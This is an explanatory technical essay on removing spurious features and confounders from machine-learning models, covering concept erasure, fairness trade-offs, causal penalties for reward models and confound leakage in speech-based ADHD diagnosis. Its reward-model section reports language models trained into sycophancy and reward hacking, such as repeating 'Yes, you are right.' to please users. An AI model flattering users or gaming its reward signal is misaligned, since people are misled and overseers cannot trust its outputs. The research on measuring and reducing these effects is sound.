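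The repair worked better on CelebA than the theory predicts. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2 per cent, while accuracy for people with only earrings stayed at 58.7 per cent. A perfect copy of the old model would have scored 33.3 per cent on that group. On toxic comments, self-training recovered only about half of the percentage point of accuracy that had been lost. Khani and Liang attribute the rest to the biased labels and to comments whose toxicity does depend on the identity term.

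### When another spurious feature takes over

Deleting one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang show this with the rule y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the spurious features s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example is again z = (1, 0, 0), where both spurious features equal 1. With both available, the learner gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. Deleting s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1.

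The implicit weight on z₂ then moves from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2. The weight on z₃ improves from −2 to 0, so some groups gain from the deletion and others lose. The weight on s₁ rises because the two spurious features point in the same direction in the training data. If they had pointed in opposite directions, deleting one could have lowered the weight on the other. The effect was modest on CelebA, where removing a hair-colour label from a network that also used the earring label lowered accuracy for people with only earrings from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

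Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found much larger shifts in image classifiers. They pasted photos of cars onto city or country backgrounds and placed another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The classifier had to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95 per cent of the time.

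After standard training, accuracy on similar images was 97.8 per cent. It fell by 14.6 points when only the background clashed with the car, by 11.3 when only the object clashed, and by 68.5 when both did. A training method that concentrates on the groups with the highest error, given information only about the background, reduced the drop from a clashing background to 4.2 points but increased the drop from a clashing object to 26.9. With information about both, the drops were 10.9 points for the background and 3.6 for the object.

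Such a result does not prove that the classifier gives the object more weight. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows in a linear model that suppressing one spurious feature can make errors more common without changing the weight on the other. Suppose the car contributes 2 points of evidence, the background 1.5 and the object 3. If only the object is misleading, the total for the right answer is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Without the background, which happened to offset part of the object's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier is wrong.

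Suppression still helps in the worst case, when both features mislead, by raising the total from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as engineers suppress more spurious features. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After the correction for background alone, the drop when both features clashed shrank from 68.5 to 56.5 points. A developer who looks only at the worst group would miss the new errors on images where the object alone misleads.

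Alavi found the same pattern in bird photos with two spurious features, a background and a watermark. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on photos where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent on the worst group. Randomising the watermarks too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. These gains depended on clean edits. With only the backgrounds randomised, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the edits also replaced the bird with the wrong kind without changing the label.

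### Large pretrained models

The problem persists in models trained on far more data. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, many training photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to test images, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across a range of models, some pretrained on billions of images. The watermark made even CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, more likely to recognise a carton.

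The ImageNet evidence that classifiers replace one spurious feature with another is weaker than the evidence that they rely on such features. Retraining a classifier on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but the test set has only 50 photos of each kind of object, so the increase is only three photos. To correct for several spurious features, Li and colleagues train a separate final layer for each one and use another classifier to weight the layers. On the car images, this cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but engineers have to know in advance which features to correct for.

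Some engineers delete a feature from inside a pretrained model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes removing components of CLIP that a language model rates at least 3 out of 5 for their relation to backgrounds or locations. Deleting a component with a middling rating may also remove evidence about the object.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four ways of reducing social bias in ten language models, including deletion of an internal direction associated with the bias. Each attempt targeted one kind of bias, about gender, race, religion or professions, and the researchers measured all four kinds afterwards. They used a score that combines coherence with an absence of stereotyped preferences. The score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6 per cent of cases, and worsened significantly on the untargeted biases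 in 31.5 per cent of measurements.

This is limited evidence that one bias replaced another, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, and most of the methods often failed even on the bias they targeted. Removing one bias does not always lead to another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training large vision-language models on artificial examples of some spurious patterns made them more accurate on patterns they had not seen. Alavi found no such transfer in a smaller network trained from scratch. Suppressing four of eight spurious features lowered its accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. A wider range of examples and better pretrained features may explain the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects. A related shift can occur when engineers penalise length while training a language model.

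A spurious feature can also be deleted when a model is used, without retraining it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models trained to grade maths solutions, each followed by a user's opinion of it. The opinion strongly predicted the correct grade in training, but this relation was reversed in the test. The models' average AUC was 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Deleting the opinion from the input raised it to 0.66. Running the model with each possible opinion and averaging its predictions raised it to 0.70.

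Deletion left the models badly calibrated. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.15 after averaging. This is probably because every training text had ended with an opinion, so a text without one was unlike the training data. But when the same models classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, deleting references to gender gave a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for averaging.

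Another approach is to correct only some predictions. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that swapping a single gender word in a clinical note changed language models' diagnoses in up to 53.5 per cent of cases, for diseases where gender should not matter. Its method uses how a model's preference between answers develops from layer to layer to decide whether to correct a prediction, and in which direction. This reduced the share of changed diagnoses from 53.5 to 38.0 per cent for hypertension and from 35.1 to 21.5 per cent for diabetes.

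## Making a model's internal representation ignore a variable: review texts and user goals

An engineer can delete an earring label or mask an identity term because each is a separate item in the input. The sentiment of a review, or the goal of the person who wrote a prompt, is spread across the whole text, so there is no single item to delete. Engineers therefore often change the model's representation, the list of numbers it computes from the text and uses to make its prediction.

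One method adds a penalty to the training loss for dependence between the representation and the variable. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two groups. If one group's scores are all 0 and the other's are half −1 and half 1, both groups average 0, but their squared scores average 0 and 1. The penalty detects this difference, which a correlation would miss.

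Another method trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the nuisance variable from the representation. The main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary's errors as large as possible.

Erasure by projection works on a finished model. The engineer trains a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict the nuisance variable from the representation. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction w, and the engineer replaces each representation z with

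z − (w · z)w,

which has no component along w. Other directions may still predict the variable, so the engineer usually trains a new probe and repeats the step several times.

### The cost of equal prediction rates

A rule that forces independence can exclude even a perfect score, as the quality and length example showed. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated the minimum error that such a rule causes in yes-or-no predictions.

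Take two groups in which 60 and 30 per cent of people truly have the positive label. A classifier whose predictions are independent of group must give a positive prediction to the same share p of each. In the first group it gets at least |0.6 − p| of the cases wrong, because the number of positive predictions does not match the number of positive labels. In the second group it gets at least |p − 0.3| wrong. Whatever p is,

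|0.6 − p| + |p − 0.3| ≥ 0.3,

so the two error rates sum to at least 0.3, and at least one group has an error rate of 15 per cent or more. More data or a better network can't change this.

The overall error rate can be low even when one group's error rate is high. If the first group makes up 90 per cent of the population, a classifier with p = 0.6 could be perfect for that group and wrong for 30 per cent of the other, giving an overall error rate of 3 per cent. Partial independence lowers the bound. If the classifier's positive rates differ by 0.1 between the groups, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.2.

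Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on data from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. The network predicted who earned that much, and the adversary predicted gender.

| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 |
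| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 |

A moderate adversary removed most of the gap while adding little error. The last step added 6.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by less than half a point. The bound does not explain that increase, since at a gap of 2.8 points it requires a sum of only 16.9. The strong adversary probably destroyed features the network needed to predict income.

Forced independence can also limit the difference between the groups' error rates. Zhao and Gordon prove this for identical representations, provided that the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule suits both groups. In the census data, however, the difference fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one.

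"Error" in this bound means disagreement with the recorded labels. If a hospital admits too few patients from one group, some disagreement with its admission records would correct its mistakes. When the labels are sound, a different requirement avoids the added error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor can satisfy a requirement of equal error rates even when the groups' true rates differ. A perfect predictor also satisfies a requirement of independence among cases with the same label, because it treats those cases alike.

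### Independence outright or given the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right requirement depends on how the data arose. Their goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that a prediction would stay the same if the nuisance variable had been different and everything it does not affect were unchanged. For example, a model that predicts whether readers will find a review helpful should not change its answer when someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!".

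Training data rarely include both versions of a text, so engineers can't enforce invariance directly, but they can enforce a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the nuisance variable does not affect, which I will call the clean part.

Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose that books attract both more positive reviews and more generous voters. Product type is then a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness, while the clean part of the text, which sentiment doesn't affect, influences helpfulness separately. Because helpfulness is a collider between the clean part and sentiment, the two are independent unless we condition on helpfulness. The right penalty here therefore requires predictions to be independent of sentiment without conditioning on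 helpfulness.

In other data the label causes the text. A reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes the review, so a model that predicts the star rating is inferring a cause from its effect. If fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than horror fans do, rating and genre correlate. The clean part of the text reflects the rating, so it correlates with genre too. Holding the rating fixed removes that correlation, so the right penalty requires the model's representation to be independent of genre given the rating.

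There is an exception when the text causes the label but the label and the nuisance variable correlate only because of data selection. The representation should then again be independent of the nuisance variable given the label, as long as the part of the text that the nuisance variable affects adds no information of its own about the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and trained a language model to predict whether the review had a high star rating. In the training data, 30 per cent of reviews with one suffix and 70 per cent of those with the other had high ratings. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that a classifier can be at most 80 per cent accurate on such data if its predictions are independent of the suffix.

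The rating causes the text, so according to the theory the representation should be independent of the nuisance variable given the label. With a penalty that encourages this, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4 per cent of the predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. With a penalty that encourages unconditional independence, the lowest figure was 2.8 per cent. A strong unconditional penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

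The next experiment used sentiment as the nuisance variable, with the star rating as a stand-in. One group of models predicted helpfulness votes, which the text causes, and another predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is a cause of the text. To test the models, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to these edits. For the clothing tag, the outright penalty made predictions more sensitive than using no penalty did.

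Veitch and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but the model probably used sentiment to meet the outright requirement. Clothing tags and sentiment were correlated in the training data, so a model that recognised clothing correctly would break that requirement. It could cancel the correlation by also responding to sentiment in the opposite direction. Residual adjustment can introduce a bias in the same way.

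The matching penalties also helped when the correlation changed. Sentiment and label agreed 30 per cent of the time in the training data, and at other rates in the test data. At 80 per cent agreement, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

In MultiNLI, a model reads pairs of sentences and has to tell whether the second contradicts the first. People wrote the second sentences to fit an assigned label, and they often used words such as "not" for contradictions. Making the representation independent of these negation words given the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, such as contradictions without a negation word, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Penalizing dependence without regard to the label brought no improvement.

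Even the right penalty can remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Detail is a mediator between sentiment and helpfulness, so a predictor invariant to sentiment has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a signal appears in the text only when both the label and the nuisance variable are positive. The signal always means that the label is positive, however the two variables are correlated, but an invariant predictor can't use it.

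The penalties also enforce only a condition that invariance implies, so a model can satisfy them and still change its answer after an edit to the nuisance variable. They discard too much information if the clean part of the text and the nuisance variable share a common cause, as quality and length might if careful writers tend to write better and longer texts.

### Causal reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied these penalties to reward models. A rater reads an answer before judging it, so the text causes the label, and the paper's causal diagram implies unconditional independence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Meta's Llama-3 8B language model on the resulting rewards.

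Their first test was of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80 per cent of the pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 per cent with the outright penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one.

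The conditional penalty should do better on these data because of how the researchers built them. They started with a preferred and a rejected answer and then attached the phrase, so the label influenced the nuisance variable. Of the answers with the phrase, 80 per cent were preferred, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. Requiring independence from the phrase would therefore rule out a perfect score, while requiring it only given the label would not. However, the user's tentative answer was correct in the prompt template, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment measures how often the model repeats a phrase and does not show that it became more truthful.

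The other tests gave less consistent results. In one, the model classified reviews as positive or negative after the researchers had filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The results in the table are averages over three concepts per collection. Bias measures how far mentioning a concept shifts predictions in either direction, and zero is best.

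| Reviews | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: outright | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: no penalty | Bias: outright | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The accuracy figures are percentages for reviews that mention the concept. The conditional penalty reduced bias most in all three collections, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by 16 points, leaving it not far above chance. A low bias score means little there, because a model that guesses at random has no bias.

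Causal direction does not explain why the better penalty differs between IMDB and Amazon, since the researchers built both datasets in the same way. Unlike the conditional penalty that Veitch and colleagues proposed, the one used here holds fixed whether an answer was preferred rather than whether the review was positive. Every review appears once with the right classification and once with the wrong one, so the concept is uncorrelated with the preference label. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

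They also tested for discrimination by measuring how much a person's age, race and gender affected the model's decisions. The average score fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the outright penalty. But under the conditional penalty, the gender score rose from 0.181 to 0.264 in prompts that only implied a person's gender. For answer length, both penalties gave a better balance between quality and brevity than a fixed length penalty.

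*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* argues against forcing whole distributions to match, because this can push together the scores of answers that differ in quality. Its method instead penalises how much the difference between two answers' representations reveals about the nuisance variable. The researchers added the same agreeable phrase to 80 per cent of their training pairs, placing it in the preferred answer 70 per cent of the time. On test pairs with the phrase in the rejected answer, an ordinary reward model was 79.7 per cent accurate, and one trained with the penalty was 86.2 per cent accurate. On unaltered pairs, accuracy rose from 86.4 to 87.2 per cent with the penalty. Ignoring the phrase was relatively safe because it had no bearing on the quality of the answers.

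### Users' goals as a confounder

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study an unwanted correlation that arises when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers, whereas in the sycophancy tests researchers created the correlation themselves. A user's goal affects both what they ask and what they prefer, which makes it a confounder. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and are more likely than other users to like them. A reward model trained on their choices may wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon.

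The experiment used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, people asked for help and judged how helpful the answers were. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing which answer in each pair was better by the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often prompt type and goal matched in the training data, from 50 per cent, where they are unrelated, to 100 per cent, as in the original collection.

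The experiment compared three reward models, all of which received the user's goal. The base model took the goal as an input alongside the text. The two-headed model computed a shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output layer for each goal. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the goal from the shared representation. The goal stood in for the type of prompt, which real data would not record. The adversary was meant to remove information about prompt type from the shared representation, while the two output layers still handled each goal separately.

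The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples where the prompt type and the user's goal did not match, such as when a user who wants helpfulness judges answers to a harmful request.

| Matching examples in training (%) | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 80 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
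| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversary helped most when overlap was small but not zero. At 90 per cent, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples were mismatched, and the adversary added 2.6 points to the two-headed model's accuracy. At 50 per cent, it added only 0.8 points, because goal and prompt type were already unrelated.

Zhao and Gordon's bound helps explain why forcing independence reduced accuracy so little here. The model predicts which of two answers a user prefers. If the order of the answers is random, users prefer the first one about half the time under either goal. The base rates are equal, so the bound does not require any loss of accuracy.

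At 100 per cent, the training data contain no mismatched examples, so it is impossible to tell from them whether prompt type or goal accounts for a preference. All three models did badly on mismatched examples, and the adversarial model did worst. The order was reversed on matched examples, where the base model scored 64.1 per cent, the two-headed model 67.9 and the adversarial model 68.4. A developer who tested only on data like the original collection would therefore choose the model that did worst on mismatched examples.

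Better data would help more than a better penalty in that situation. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between goal and prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters to explain their choices, since real preference data rarely include a user's goal.

### Erasure through a probe

Adversarial training and projection both depend on a classifier that predicts the nuisance variable, and that classifier may use features the model should keep. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when other features predict the nuisance variable perfectly. The proof concerns classifiers trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. If the cases nearest the boundary also differ in a feature the model should keep, the classifier can widen the gap by giving that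 feature some weight.

For example, let a representation consist of two numbers, m for a person's profession and p for gender. The ideal probe for gender has the direction (0, 1), but suppose that training gives (0.6, 0.8). Projection then replaces m with

0.64m − 0.48p.

A classifier that used only the sign of m now depends on gender. If two people both have m = 1, but one has p = 2 and the other has p = −2, the classifier receives −0.32 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so it assigns them different professions. After this projection, all the representations lie on a single line, and a second projection along that line would remove everything.

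Kumar and colleagues tested projection on classifiers that did not use the nuisance variable, because they were trained only on examples that shared the same value of it. Projection should have left these classifiers unchanged. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and sentence length was the nuisance. Repeated projection reduced its accuracy from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, the level of random guessing, and did so faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, accuracy also fell to the level of guessing unless negation words and the label were uncorrelated.

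Engineers often stop projecting when accuracy starts to fall, but this can leave a classifier that relies on the nuisance more than the original did. In the artificial task, when length and label agreed in 80 per cent of examples, changing the length at that stage shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Some researchers treat a fall in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model had used the erased variable. That inference is unsafe, because accuracy also fell in these clean classifiers.

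Adversarial training did somewhat better on MultiNLI, where it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words. But it made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use them. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the nuisance variable, it made no significant difference.

The adversary's accuracy is a poor guide to whether removal has worked. If the label and the nuisance agree in 80 per cent of cases, an adversary can predict the nuisance with about 80 per cent accuracy from the wanted features alone. That accuracy could therefore mean that the nuisance features are gone or that some remain. Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier's accuracy on cases where the label and the nuisance disagree, and comparing it with a clean classifier's.

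Their results do not rule out erasure without a trained probe, such as Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction from reward models. But a direction found by comparing wordy and concise answers can also include features worth keeping if the two sets differ in quality.

Newer methods try to limit how much useful information is lost during erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove a variable gradually and track how much useful information disappears at each stage. They found that less was lost in more capable models, whose representations keep different concepts better separated. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, allows only changes that keep a representation close to those of natural texts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a conflict that neither approach can avoid.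 If the wanted content itself reveals the nuisance variable, no method can fully preserve the content and fully erase the variable.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when a model can provably recover the wanted factors behind a text. They first consider a nuisance that the engineer can measure through a proxy, such as answer length. They assume that each text corresponds to exactly one set of underlying factors, and that the proxy varies enough to change the probability of any event that depends on the unwanted factors. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited data, a model that reproduces the distribution of the texts recovers all the information in the wanted factors and none from the unwanted ones.

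The theorem guarantees that the model recovers the "wanted" factors, which the paper defines as those independent of the stand-in. If the stand-in is length and better answers tend to be longer, quality counts as unwanted. The guarantee then covers only what is unrelated to length, which may be much less than what raters value.

The researchers tested the method on artificial correlations like those of Wang and colleagues, and varied the correlation at test time. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy (%) across the correlations tested.

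| Reward model | Agreeable phrase | Concept in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| Penalty of Wang and colleagues | 54 | 34 |
| Recovered wanted factors | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

Much of the improvement in the last column may come from the new representation rather than from removing the unwanted factors. A reward model that used both the wanted and unwanted factors from that representation reached 55 per cent accuracy. Removing the unwanted factors added 5 points, though it also reduced the average bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

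Ng and colleagues also prove a result for an unmeasured nuisance, which relies on differences between raters. If one rater's choices depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The theorem assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, with enough variation in the weights. It also assumes that every rater cares about all the wanted factors and that no unwanted factor influences every rater. If all the raters preferred long answers, that last condition would fail, and the method would treat length as part of what people want.

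## Diagnosing ADHD from speech: when subtracting a confounder writes it into the data

Erasure by projection corrects a representation that a network has already computed, but medical researchers more often correct the inputs before they train a model. Suppose they want to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. Many people with ADHD are also depressed, and depression can change how people speak, so a model that seems to detect ADHD may be detecting depression instead.

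The usual remedy is confound regression, which applies residual adjustment, the method for subtracting the effect of length from a reward, to each input feature instead. With a depression score as the nuisance variable, the correction for loudness is

corrected loudness = loudness − (a + b × depression score),

where a and b come from a linear regression of loudness on the depression score. The researchers then train the model on the corrected features. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, this is the right way to treat the inputs of a linear regression. Each corrected feature has zero correlation with the depression score in the data used for the fit. But it can still contain information about depression, and Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that the subtraction itself can put that information there.

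### How subtraction reveals the group

Suppose half of the speakers are depressed, and a feature records whether each speaker paused during a task (1) or not (0). Of the depressed speakers, 52 per cent paused, compared with 50 per cent of the others. With only two groups, the regression predicts each group's average, so the correction subtracts 0.52 from the feature for depressed speakers and 0.50 for everyone else.

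| Speaker | Corrected value if paused | Corrected value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Not depressed | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The original feature barely predicted depression. Guessing that speakers who paused were depressed and the rest were not would be right 51 per cent of the time. The corrected feature has four values, each of which occurs in only one group. A decision tree, which sorts cases by comparing features with thresholds, can therefore identify every depressed speaker with thresholds at 0, 0.49 and −0.51. A logistic regression, being linear, would give the corrected feature a weight of zero because its average is the same in both groups.

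Rounded measurements can leak in a similar way. If a recording's loudness is rounded to 6.3 and the correction subtracts 0.01 times a depression score of 4, the result is 6.26, and the second decimal place reveals the score.

Even features with unlimited precision can leak if their distributions have different shapes in the two groups. Suppose a feature is close to 2 for everyone who is not depressed, while half of the depressed speakers have values near 0 and half near 2. The group averages are 2 and 1. Subtracting each group's average puts the speakers without depression near 0 and the depressed ones near −1 or 1. Before the correction, a value near 2 could have come from either group, but afterward the groups don't overlap.

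Correcting a new speaker's features requires that speaker's own depression score, so the leak also affects speakers who weren't in the training data. Testing the model on new speakers therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

### Using the label as the confounder

Hamdan and colleagues devised a stress test that uses the label itself as the confounder. No real confounder can be more closely related to the label, and removing it successfully should leave little information for predicting the label.

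They first tried this on bank customer data, using a small decision tree to predict who would take out a term deposit. The tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the label was "removed", although the features had barely changed. The median correlation between the original and corrected features was 0.99.

To check whether the correction had uncovered real information, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroys its relation to the label. The tree then had an AUC of 0.48 without correction, about the same as guessing, and 0.99 with it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) reported 0.52 and 0.98 for this test in the preprint, also titled *Confound-leakage*.

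They repeated the stress test on ten public benchmark datasets. The table shows how often removing the label improved predictions by a meaningful amount.

| Model | Datasets with improved predictions (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 7 |
| Small neural network | 7 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 5 |

Logistic regression did worse after the correction, as it should. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models, though they do not rule it out.

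Real confounders don't track the label perfectly, so the researchers also created artificial ones that correlated with it at 0.2 to 0.8. Correcting for at least one of these improved a random forest's predictions on five of the ten datasets, and leakage increased with the strength of the correlation. When the researchers shuffled the features before correcting them, the corrected features still predicted the label better than chance on nine datasets. Leakage can therefore occur without raising a model's score on the unshuffled features.

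Very small imbalances are enough to cause leakage. In one simulation, a yes-or-no feature was perfectly balanced between the two labels, and nothing leaked. Swapping two values in each part of the data then raised the AUC after correction to 1.00, compared with 0.52 without correction. On two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset, removing the label raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5.

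More features also create more opportunities for leakage. After the correction, a random forest using 100 skewed random features unrelated to the target explained 23 per cent of the target's variation. With 100 bell-shaped features, it explained none.

### Depression and ADHD

The ADHD study used 6,016 speech features from recordings of 126 people, half of whom had ADHD. Hamdan and colleagues trained random forests and tested them by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing and trains on the rest. They fitted the corrections only on the training part, as good practice requires.

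| Correction | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Age, sex, education and depression | 0.86 |
| Depression only | 0.91 |
| Depression only, after shuffling the features | 0.84 |

The first two rows show that the model scored much higher at detecting ADHD after the researchers corrected for four nuisance variables. But the correction had written depression scores into the features, and those scores correlated with ADHD at 0.61. The last row shows that a model can reach 0.84 with no information from speech.

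In most of the earlier cases, harmful adjustment lowered a classifier's accuracy or gave a biased estimate with no sign of whether the estimate had improved. Here the harmful step improves the main measure of quality, so a developer has a reason to keep it. A clinic that used such a model could diagnose ADHD in people who only have depression and miss it in people who have ADHD without depression.

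Because the features were continuous, Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leakage to differences in the shapes of the distributions. Correcting for depression replaced all ten of the forest's most important features. A tree using only the top two new features improved from 0.61 to 0.70 after correction. Fitting the regressions only on people without ADHD, a common variant in clinical research, did not prevent leakage. The AUC still rose to 0.83, and with shuffled features it rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

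Leakage can occur when adjusting for any variable related to the label, even a genuine confounder that it is right to adjust for. The researchers could not have foreseen it from a causal diagram, as they might have with collider bias, which requires the adjusted variable to be a common effect.

Leakage does not always occur, even on similar data. In *Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD*, von Polier, Ahlers and colleagues (2025) compared 387 patients with 204 healthy people and obtained an AUC of 0.77 after correcting for sex, age and education. Worried about leakage, they repeated their analyses without the correction, and the AUCs changed by at most 0.05. Adding depression to the correction made no difference either, although depression scores averaged 13.3 in the patients and 3.2 in the healthy group.

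The same study compared the ADHD patients with 100 psychiatric patients who did not have ADHD but had similar depression scores, averaging 14.9. The AUC fell to 0.60. The model may therefore have been detecting mental illness in general, though von Polier and colleagues point out that the comparison group also had many ADHD symptoms.

### What the checks can detect

The simplest check is to compare a model's performance with and without the correction. Removing a nuisance variable usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so an improvement is a reason to investigate, though it may be genuine. If ADHD slightly raises the pitch of a person's voice, the much larger difference between men and women may hide the effect, and subtracting that difference would make ADHD easier to detect.

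Shuffling the features helps to tell these explanations apart. Shuffled features contain no hidden signal for the correction to uncover, so if a model trained on them beats chance, its information must come from the nuisance variable. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) used the speech of 231 healthy people to predict 66 measures of mental performance. Only two were reasonably predictable, both of them times on a test of attention and mental flexibility. This result agreed with earlier research, but it still needed the shuffling check because the predictions were worse without the correction for sex, age and education.

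The researchers then shuffled the features 1,000 times. For one of the two measures, the original model explained 26 per cent of the variation, but a fifth of the shuffled versions did at least as well. For the other, it explained about 20 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of the shuffled versions matched it, so speech probably contributed something.

Shuffling the features can also miss leakage, because it destroys their relation to the confounder as well as to the target. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a feature and a target that were related only through a confounder with two values. Correcting for the confounder raised the share of variation explained from 29 to 42 per cent, an increase that had to be leakage, but with shuffled features the share stayed at about zero. Shuffling only within each confounder group revealed the problem, but this is hard to do with a continuous confounder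 or several confounders at once.

In their preprint, Hamdan and colleagues propose another check, which is to train a model only on the part that the regression subtracts, a + b × depression score. If the correction helps by removing noise, this part should predict the label no better than the original features do. In the simulation where shuffling missed the problem, the subtracted part explained 51 per cent of the variation, compared with 29 per cent for the original feature. In the ADHD data, it gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the original features. With the weaker artificial confounders, the subtracted part did better than the original features on three of the ten datasets.

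However, when there is only one nuisance variable, the subtracted part of every feature is a rescaled copy of it. The check then measures how well the nuisance variable predicts the label by itself, so it would give the same warning for a linear model into which nothing leaks. This shows how much information could leak. Shuffling can show whether some actually does. In the ADHD study both methods gave 0.84, so the forest trained on shuffled features had apparently recovered nearly everything the depression score could reveal about ADHD.

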